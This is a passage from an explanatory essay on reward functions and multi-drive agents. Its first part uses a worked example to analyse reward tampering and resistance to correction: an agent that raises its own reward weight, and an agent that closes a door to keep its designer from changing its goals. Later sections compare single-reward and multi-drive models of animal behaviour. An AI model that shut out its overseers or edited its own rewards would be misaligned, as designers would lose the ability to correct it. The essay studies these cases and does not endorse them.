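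This remedy has its own drawback. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) distinguishes agents that consider how a new reward function would change their later behavior from agents that ignore this. An agent that considers it has a reason to preserve its present reward function, because actions chosen under a new one might not serve its present goals. In one example, such an agent can gather rocks or diamonds. It avoids the user, who could change its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks.

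To compare the possibilities, suppose an agent at the fork gets one unit of food whenever it turns left and one unit of water whenever it turns right, forever, with γ = 0.9. Its weights are 1 for food and 0 for water. On different days, it meets a lever and an open door. Pulling the lever takes one step and raises the food weight to 10. If the agent leaves the door open, a designer will come in after the current step and change the weights to 0 for food and 1 for water. Closing the door takes one step and keeps the designer out for good.

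| How the agent judges a plan | Pull the lever, or eat | Close the door, or eat |
|---|---|---|
| By the weights it will have at each step | 90 against 10: pulls | 9 against 10: leaves it open |
| By its current weights, expecting its behavior to change | 9 against 10: eats | 9 against 1: closes it |
| By its current weights, ignoring any change in its behavior | 9 against 10: eats | 9 against 10: leaves it open |

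The first agent is the ordinary reward maximizer with its weights in the state. It accepts correction because it will enjoy the water afterward as much as it now enjoys the food, but it also rewrites its own weights, which is a more direct version of making itself hungry. The second agent has no reason to pull the lever, but it stops the designer from changing its weights, because after the change it would turn right and get no more food, which is a very bad outcome by its current weights.

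The third agent behaves best on both days, but only because it expects to keep eating after the designer's visit, when in fact it will turn right. For the same reason, it wouldn't close the door against an intruder who meant to give it harmful weights.

The component-value agent judges outcomes by its current weights, so it belongs in one of the last two rows, and its learning method determines which. If its components predict what the whole agent will do, and it has met the designer often enough, its food component will learn that food stops after the designer visits. The agent will then learn to close the door, without any explicit plan to protect its weights. If each component instead assumes that the agent will take the action best for that component, the food component won't register the visits, but an agent with such components can wait at the fork forever.

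Byrnes's instant control is therefore safest in an agent that doesn't model changes to its own weights, but capable agents probably will model them. *Reward Function Design* mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, in effect editing their reward function to agree with their learned values. We approve of these people because we share their aims, but an AI that did the same to the rewards its designers gave it would be much harder to predict.

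### What a list of drives assumes

A theorist who assumes several drives can explain away behavior that doesn't fit the theory as easily as one who assumes a single reward. If a hungry animal goes to the water, the theorist can say that its weight for water was higher than expected, or add another drive, such as one for turning right.

Extra drives also add numbers to fit. Suppose an animal with three drives chooses among five foods. In one bodily condition, a vector account needs 18 numbers, 15 for what the foods contain and three for the drive weights, while a scalar account needs only five, one for each food. Over ten conditions, the scalar account needs 50 numbers, and the vector account needs 45 if its weights can vary freely between conditions. The vector account needs far fewer numbers only if a rule determines the weights. If each weight is the shortfall from a set point, and we can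 measure the levels in the body, the vector account needs 18 numbers for all ten conditions, 15 for the foods and three for the set points.

It's also unclear which drives belong on the list. Juice could satisfy one drive for juice, two for sugar and water, or others for sweetness and coolness. Vamplew and colleagues treat hunger as several objectives, since a body needs many nutrients, and they cite work by Schwartz and colleagues that identifies ten basic human values. An engineer can choose whichever components are useful to inspect, as Byrnes recommends, but a biologist who proposes a list needs evidence that the animal divides its needs that way.

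Separate drives can also hide connections between needs. Dulberg and colleagues assume that each bodily level in their simulated animal rises only when the animal acquires the matching resource. Their world contained nothing like juice, which serves two needs, or dry food, which relieves hunger but causes thirst. A modeler can handle these cases by letting juice raise two levels and dry food lower the water level. It is harder to use separate drives to model food and water that are worth more together than apart, which a scalar reward on the combined state can express directly.

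An experimenter can test a list of drives without leaving any numbers to adjust. Suppose an animal has just two drives, for food and water. When hungry, it values a unit of food at 0.8, a unit of water at 0.3 and a slice of melon at 0.45. When thirsty, it values them at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.65. The melon therefore counts as 0.3 units of food and 0.7 units of water. In a third condition where the animal values food and water at 0.5 each, it must also value the melon at 0.5.

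If the animal values the melon at 0.6 instead, the account with two drives and a weighted sum is wrong. The animal may have a third drive, perhaps for sweetness, or its needs for food and water may interact. An unrestricted reward on the combined state could fit 0.6 without any change, but it could also have fitted any other number.
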